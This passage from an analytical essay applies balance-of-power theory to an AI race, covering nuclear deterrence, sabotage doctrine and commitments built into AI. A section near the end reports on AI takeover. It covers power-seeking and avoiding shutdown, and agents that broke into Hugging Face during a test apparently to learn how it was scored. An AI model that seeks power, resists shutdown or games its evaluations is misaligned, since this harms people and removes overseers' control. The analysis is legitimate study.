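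- One country wins and gains a DSA over all other actors.
- Humans lose control of the AI, which leads to their extinction or permanent loss of power.
- A country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war.

Rivals are more likely to go to war against the leader if they can see or predict its progress, because they then know when they must act. If they can't, the leader may reach a decisive strategic advantage before anyone tries to stop it.

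Smaller countries hardly matter in this model, so adding a hundred middle powers would change nothing. They have little chance of building superintelligence and can't force a superpower to stop. They can ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager", but if it won, it could do as it liked with them. This conclusion seems too pessimistic while one country, such as Taiwan, still makes chips that the leader can't do without.

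The assumption that the lead can only grow is also doubtful. In RAND's simulations, the two blocs moved back towards parity in about a fifth of the runs. Conjecture itself expects no single factor to determine the outcome if AI progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. Even a lead that kept growing would bring world domination only if it also protected the leader from its rivals' weapons.

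### Why nuclear retaliation might survive

Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack early, doubts that AI would provide this protection. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Until nuclear weapons existed, an attacker had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy that country's cities. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even after its own army has lost. An AI leader's largest cities could therefore be destroyed even if it won every battle.

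North Korea shows how much nuclear deterrence protects a weak state. It has a tiny economy, 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. It would need a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined major power if it had no nuclear weapons, but its arsenal means it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has a far larger arsenal and still has not forced it to disarm.

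AI would remove this protection only if it made possible either an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survive an attack. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A country can spread its weapons among submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers, and use decoys. The attacker would need thousands of machines and people to work as planned on the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse the attack.

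An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a country's 200 nuclear weapons, independently of the others, would destroy all of them in only 13 per cent of attempts. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, it would succeed in 82 per cent. The chances may not be independent, however, because an attack that disabled the country's whole command system would stop every weapon at once. Fearon expects countries to respond by isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and thinks the damage from such an attack would probably be temporary.

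Missile defence also has to work against an enemy that can keep adapting, for instance by building more missiles, making their paths unpredictable, or delivering its weapons in some other way. Fearon argues that some limits apply to any intelligence, however great. If a general picks a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can determine the result before the order goes out.

A leader could decide to attack without being certain of success, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the smallest prize that makes a first strike worthwhile:

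V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if the strike fails and I is what the strike costs in any case. Suppose the damage is 1,000 units and the fixed cost is 10. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the prize must be worth 1,020 units. At 90 per cent it must be worth 122, and at 99 per cent only 20. AI could therefore weaken deterrence considerably without making a first strike perfect.

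Fearon would reply that nobody could measure π. An AI's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of success would rest on a model of a war that nobody has fought, and if the estimate were wrong, the leader could lose its cities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that a leader has a DSA only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require demanding technical conditions.

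Fearon is less confident about wars below the nuclear threshold. The first country to use advanced AI well in battle might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. It could have a large advantage, at least for a time, if it alone could find every hole in its own networks and disable the enemy's. That possibility looks more important since GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network, although the network had no human defenders. Fearon guesses that AI would generally favour the defence, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross the ground between the two armies. A good drone design is also useless until factories build the drone and soldiers learn to use it.

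### How large a lead would be enough

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises another objection to the dominance doctrine. A country's advantage from AI may depend on how far its AI is ahead of a particular rival's. AI at level 30 might defeat a country with AI at level 15, yet achieve little against one at level 29. Supporters of a race often imagine instead that at some level of ability, AI becomes decisive against everyone who has not yet reached it.

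China's measured lag of four to seven months is probably closer to the gap between levels 29 and 30 than to the gap between 15 and 30. AISI's network tests are evidence of thresholds for individual tasks, but world domination would require success at many tasks, including building things. Some of those tasks would probably remain hard for the leader's AI even if it could do others immediately.

Rivals could also stop the lead from growing. They could steal the leader's model. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to have reached only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth protects against the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. They could also train their own models to imitate the leader's by using its public services. But a stolen model does not come with the chips to run it. On Segal's figures, China could run only about a fifth as many copies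 of the same model as the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these arguments conclusive. AI may make computer systems easier to defend, which would make theft harder, and AI that improves itself could quickly open a large gap. They conclude that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than supporters of a race believe, but they don't rule it out.

In October 2026, the same two philosophers and the political scientist Matthew Rendall replied to Fearon in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Fearon had doubted whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since by hypothesis people cannot conceive of it. They answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. For example, viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They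 suggest that people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

The comparison with gorillas is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike would work. Fearon had already objected that if we can credit AI with any power we imagine, no policy can protect against it and the discussion becomes pointless. He admits he has no answer to AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders. His argument seems strongest for AI that does what human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. For AI far beyond that, the limits he identifies from physics and chance still hold, but his confidence that defenders would always find a countermeasure is harder to justify.

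The other reply is that even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike would fail, a government that believes its rival could carry one out may fire first in a crisis. The editors of Kreps and colleagues' collection say that two other contributors, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, make the same point. OpenAI has written that AI is becoming capable enough to begin disrupting the foundations of international stability, and a worried government might take that as a warning.

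### Survival without parity

If retaliation works, a stronger side can't always take everything. Niou and Ordeshook's theorem assumes that it can, so it gives A's rivals no protection in the system of 160, 50, 40, 30 and 20 units.

Now suppose each smaller state can destroy 100 of A's units unless A disarms it first. E has 20 units, so attacking it leaves A better off, on average, only if A's chance of disarming it is above 80 per cent. For B, which has 50 units, the chance must be above 50 per cent. E, the weakest state, is now the safest, because it can do as much damage as the others and has less worth taking. A government that cared more about its own survival than about average gains would want much better odds before it attacked either E or B.

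This is close to Kaplan's unit veto system. Weak actors no longer need rough parity or a coalition to survive. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win, even if it is weaker. North Korea's government, for example, cares more about staying in power than any other country cares about removing it.

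The number of actors also affects whether a leader could disarm all its rivals. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader that is one of them faces eight other arsenals. If it has a 95 per cent chance of disarming each country and the chances are independent, its chance of disarming all eight is about 66 per cent. With only four such rivals, it would be about 81 per cent. The rivals don't need a treaty or joint command to benefit from their numbers, because each can retaliate by itself. But a single discovery, such as a method of finding any submarine in any ocean, could defeat all the arsenals in the same way, and eight would then give hardly more protection than one.

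Nuclear deterrence would also leave most countries exposed. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons, and a dominant AI power might doubt that a nuclear-armed ally would risk its own cities to defend them. The leader could then conquer much of the world but still lack a DSA, because the other eight nuclear-armed countries could hurt it badly.

Fearon worries less about conquest than about AI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, AI could increase the number of actors able to do terrible damage while concentrating wealth in one country. The new actors wouldn't make the system more stable, because a government can't easily deter an enemy that has no territory or whose identity it doesn't know.

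### Whether rivals would act first

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong motive for preventive war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with the Cold War, when each superpower could survive by waiting because its ability to retaliate deterred the other. The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race dominates the loser in every field, so the loser has no second strike and waiting doesn't make it safe. The contrast depends on the loser having no second strike, which Fearon disputes. If the loser still has its submarines, it can retaliate, so it can wait safely.

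Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why governments might not attack. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over work that looks harmless from outside. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. They think a state might take such a risk again, especially if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

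Sabotage could be an alternative to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would disrupt a rival's project to build superintelligence, covertly if possible and by force if necessary. If each side knows this, neither should try for a monopoly. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, the paper proposes that states set out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that measures like these could turn the temptation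 into stable deterrence.

MAIM would make the balance of power less dependent on coalitions. A follower that could keep interrupting the leader's work wouldn't need to match the leader's strength or find allies with more than half of the total.

For this to work, each state has to know which actions are forbidden to its rivals and be able to detect them. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, finds the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that won't. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard reliable observation is.

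Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the line in a given year. If a rival's spies detect 80 per cent of real crossings and wrongly report a crossing in 10 per cent of the years when none occurs, more than half of their alarms are false. Having more states watch the leader would make a secret breakthrough less likely, but would also increase the chance that one of them attacks by mistake. If each rival independently has a 5 per cent chance a year of acting on a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with two rivals and 34 per cent with eight.

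Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI questions whether it could deny a rival progress, and Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the victim may not know whom to blame or be able to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI without stopping it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would continue to spread. Eventually, developers might not need large data centres. If the leader protected its computers well enough against hacking and spies, its rivals could threaten only military attacks. The threat deters only a government that already believes others fear its AI enough to carry it out.

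These objections weaken the claim that MAIM would bring stability more than the prediction that states will interfere with each other's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves think MAIM might gain time for safety research or an agreement, but they can't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than an unrestrained race would.

### An AI system as the predominant actor

In the cases so far, the leading country controls its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the risk of losing that control as another obstacle to a national DSA. Very fast AI self-improvement could give a country a large enough lead, but it would also leave less time to make the AI safe. A country that lost control of its AI could not use its lead, however far behind its rivals were.

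Superintelligence might then itself become "the hierarch", as Rendall and colleagues put it. The result would resemble Kaplan's hierarchical system, with a machine as the universal actor. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI with the wrong goal could harm people without hating them, merely because they were in the way.

How likely this is remains very uncertain. Researchers have already seen AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had ordered them to do it, though the attack was far short of taking over a country. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent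 of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how powerful AI will become. They disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. Evidence that superintelligence could overcome any nuclear deterrent therefore supports both views. A government that races because it believes one country will dominate should also take the possibility of extinction seriously.

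Nuclear deterrence would work poorly against an AI leader. North Korea is safe because its enemies don't want to lose their cities, but an AI might not care about losing any city. If it had spread copies of itself to computers around the world, a government could attack it only by attacking other countries or its own territory. The AI would still depend on power stations and chip factories, and therefore on the people who run them, at least until robots could do their work.

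Every government would have a reason to join a coalition against an AI leader. But the AI could offer a weak government help against stronger neighbours, and a government with little to lose might accept. Like Kamenev and Zinoviev when they allied with Stalin, that government would risk helping a future master, and it would know even less about its ally's aims than they knew about his.

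## What a dominant AI power would do with its rivals

If a country gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and kept control of its AI, its rivals would survive only if it chose to spare them. It would no longer need allies, so Kaplan's main reason for restraint would no longer apply. No country has had a DSA, and even Ming China, the closest historical case, had other reasons for restraint. The evidence is therefore limited to what people say the leading country should do and arguments about what it would have reason to do. Those statements are weak evidence of how a government would use such power, because people wrote them before anyone had it.

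### Four ways to treat a rival

A leader could destroy a rival by annexing it or replacing its government. It could disarm the rival, removing its nuclear weapons and most of its other forces. It could ban the rival from ever developing advanced AI but otherwise leave it to govern itself. Or it could share the benefits of its own AI and let the rival regain equality.

| Treatment | Limited aims | Readmission |
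|---|---|---|
| Destruction | No | No |
| Disarmament | Only if the rival can rearm later | No |
| Permanent ban on advanced AI, with domestic independence | At first | No |
| Shared benefits and a path back to equality | Yes | Yes |

Kaplan's rule on limited aims protects essential actors. A rival that survives as a state with its own government but can never again be a major power is no longer an essential actor, so reducing it to that position would break the rule. Germany was disarmed in 1919 and rearmed within twenty years, but a country disarmed by a leader with far better AI might never be able to rearm.

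If AI comes to determine how rich and strong countries are, the ban would leave the rival a little poorer and weaker relative to other countries every year, even though it would keep its territory, its laws and perhaps its army.

Sharing benefits with rivals doesn't count as readmitting them unless it includes a path to equality. If A's inventions doubled everyone's resources in the system of 160, 50, 40, 30 and 20 units, A would still have 53 per cent of the total and could still defeat its four rivals together.

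*Demonstrating Restraint* calls it "trampling" when a leading country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Fear of trampling could drive rivals to start a preventive war, even if the leading country has no such plan.

### Aschenbrenner's offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early proposal for sparing the losers in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and, once they are clearly going to win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. The winners would promise not to interfere in their adversaries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and a non-proliferation regime. Aschenbrenner thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost. The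 winners would also have a reason to offer terms, because they would want to avoid a last-minute attack on their AI projects.

This promise meets Kaplan's rule on limited aims but not his rule on readmitting rivals. China would keep its government and grow richer, but would have to do without the technology that Aschenbrenner expects to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else.

His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology, and American military power backed the arrangement. The 1968 treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have the weapons, so the precedent is a lasting division between two classes of state. The regime is also less strict than an AI regime would be, because the five can deter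 one another and any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. If a single country enforced a ban on AI, no other country could deter it, and it could hardly let anyone leave.

The timing of the offer also works against the losers. Their main bargaining tool is the threat of sabotage, which weakens as the leader pulls ahead. They could get the best terms before the leader has won, but they need it to keep its promise afterwards. France was luckier in 1815, when its conquerors had quarrelled and two of them wanted its help. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with superintelligence will find it difficult to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He is thinking mainly of dictators, but his plan would give an American president the same power.

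### A world with one decision-maker

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) could also impose the ban without offering anything in return. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leader could use threats or force to stop all other AI programmes, which would make its dominance permanent.

Some supporters of the doctrine prefer a diplomatic version, in which a coalition of democracies would stay ahead, press other countries into a non-proliferation regime and perhaps encourage democratic reform. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amadori and colleagues point out that supporters of this vision regard China as a serious contender and don't confidently predict that the democracies will win.

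Either version would come close to a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It needn't use all its powers. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, and that people hardly notice in daily life. A country that enforced an AI ban and nothing else would be a singleton of this kind. It would let other countries choose their own laws and governments, but it could withdraw that freedom.

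Kaplan's list of systems includes a similar type, the "universal" system, which *A Multi-Bloc Model of The International System* describes as having essentially one actor, with nation-states surviving as administrative and local political units. If the singleton were a democratic republic, people in the defeated countries could have the same vote as people in the winning one. Kaplan's rules protect a different kind of equality, since the fifth tells states to resist anyone who wants to set up an authority above them.

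Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, and he sees advantages in a good one. It could end arms races, which independent states may be unable to do. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. It would have no better-run neighbours to lose people to, learn from or fall behind, as a badly governed country may today. With good enough surveillance, it might last for ever. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton created before anyone has a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly than one that a winner sets up afterwards.

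### Why a leader would refuse to have equals

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees a state could give about its AI. One is that the AI will not much affect the balance of power among the major states. The other is only that the AI will not threaten other countries' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance shifts. The sovereignty guarantee would be enough for limited aims, but readmission requires the balance-of-power guarantee.

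In Niou and Ordeshook's 1986 model, a small transfer of resources would restore the balance. If A has 160 of 300 units and gives 10 to B, A has exactly half, and the other four become essential in the game-theoretic sense. A is still safe and loses only its ability to dominate them.

With AI, that safety might not last. After the gift, B has 60 units. Suppose B starts its own AI boom and doubles its resources every year while the others' resources stay the same. After two years it has 240 units, as much as all the others combined. A would expect this, since it got ahead the same way.

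Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument against arms control in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each still had thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could come to dominate its rivals.

A leader whose safety depends on its rivals never catching up can't readmit them as equals. It can let them survive and even prosper, but it can't let them become strong enough to affect anyone's plans, so they would no longer be essential in either sense. The difficulty would ease if AI progress levelled off, or if defence became so strong that a rival's progress no longer threatened anyone. The leader could then safely lift the ban, though it might be reluctant to if it had grown used to being in charge.

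An appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* expresses the problem as a game. Let V be what an aggressive leader would gain by dominating its rivals and m the penalty it would pay for breaking a promise not to. It keeps the promise only if m is at least V. Now suppose that sparing the rivals also gives them a chance to catch up, and that the leader counts this as a loss of r. It then keeps its word only if

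m > V + r.

If V is 100 and r is 40, a penalty of 100 is no longer enough; it must exceed 140. A path back to equality makes r larger, so other countries should find a promise of readmission harder to believe than a promise of survival alone.

The leader can't prove its good intentions just by making sacrifices beforehand. An aggressive leader would make them too, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. The leader's intentions may also change when its government changes. If each new administration has a 90 per cent chance of honouring the promise, the chance that five in a row honour it is 59 per cent.

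*Demonstrating Restraint* is more optimistic about cases in which rivals doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, or that the United States would use one against them. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. Rivals might also be content with a promise that lasted only until they caught up. But a leader that feared losing its lead would have a reason to break the promise before then.

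### Commitments built into AI

Parity stops a leading state from breaking its promises because other states can punish it. Several recent proposals would use technology to hold the leader to its promises instead. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, suggest designing AI agents that obey their government unless an order would violate a particular treaty. They recognise that countries behind in AI may expect the leader to drop its promises to share benefits once the gap is wide enough. If the leader's own AI refused to help it break the treaty, they argue, the promise could become nearly irrevocable. A government that relied on AI for most of its administration and fighting would find the treaty very hard to break.

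The main objection is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably refuse illegal orders. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that a model can reflect on the law and refuse an order that breaks it. Even if models can do this, other countries would have to check every advanced system they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. The leader could also train a successor without the restriction, or ask a treaty-following AI for a harmless-looking invention and then use it to build weapons.

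*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its word. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's computing power. If it put a third of its chips in escrow and the host seized them, its share would fall to half. If the host destroyed them instead, the United States would still have two-thirds of what was left. It might also be strong enough to take the chips back, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival, before the host could react.

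Another idea in the same paper is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that the leader had few weapons of any other kind, and that it couldn't trigger the shield by faking an attack on itself.

Unbreakable commitments could also make a leader more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they can prevent people from changing course when the stakes are high, and can enable extortion and brinkmanship. A leader could bind its AI to attack any country that started an AI programme. Other countries would have to take that threat seriously even if they thought no human president would carry it out. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect binding commitments to create opportunities for cooperation and coercion.

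### Checks at home

A rival might feel safer if many people in the leading country had to agree before it attacked anyone. American presidents have ordered limited attacks without asking Congress first, as in Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, along with tighter rules on reporting covert action. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might miss an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

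Public opinion could be another check. Davidson, in the Forethought article, doubts that Americans would want to shut other democracies out of trade and make everyone poorer so that their own country could dominate. This reluctance would protect Germany better than China, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their country seems to benefit.

A more serious objection is that superintelligence could free the leader from its own institutions. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overrides every political and military authority. An engineer or a hacker might gain that control through a backdoor. Until now, rulers have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a ruler no longer needs their consent if AI does their jobs.

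### Sharing power within the leading coalition

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, quotes Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If all members had to agree before using that superiority, any of them could veto an attack on an outsider. But the veto would offer little protection if one member could ignore the others.

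On Davidson's figures, the main American allies produce 25.5 per cent of world output and the United States produces 25, so the allies can just outweigh it if they all act together. They no longer could if American output grew by a little over 2 per cent while theirs stayed the same. The United States already has far more computing power than all of them combined. To have a real share of power, the allies would need many more chips of their own or control of something the United States can't replace.

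The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", would set terms for such a coalition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises them: members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. If China could join on the same terms as other countries, membership would be a route to readmission. But a coalition that exists to stay ahead of China has an obvious reason to exclude it. Power-sharing would then protect members from one another, while outsiders would still face the supply restrictions.

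Rivals would have more influence over the terms if they negotiated before anyone had won. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to produce a standoff, though they don't want it to last for decades. Rivals could negotiate during that standoff. The co-authors argue that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI would then have an incentive to be open about their work and accept verification, because this makes sabotage or attack less likely. A country that had already won would have much less reason to accept inspections by its rivals.
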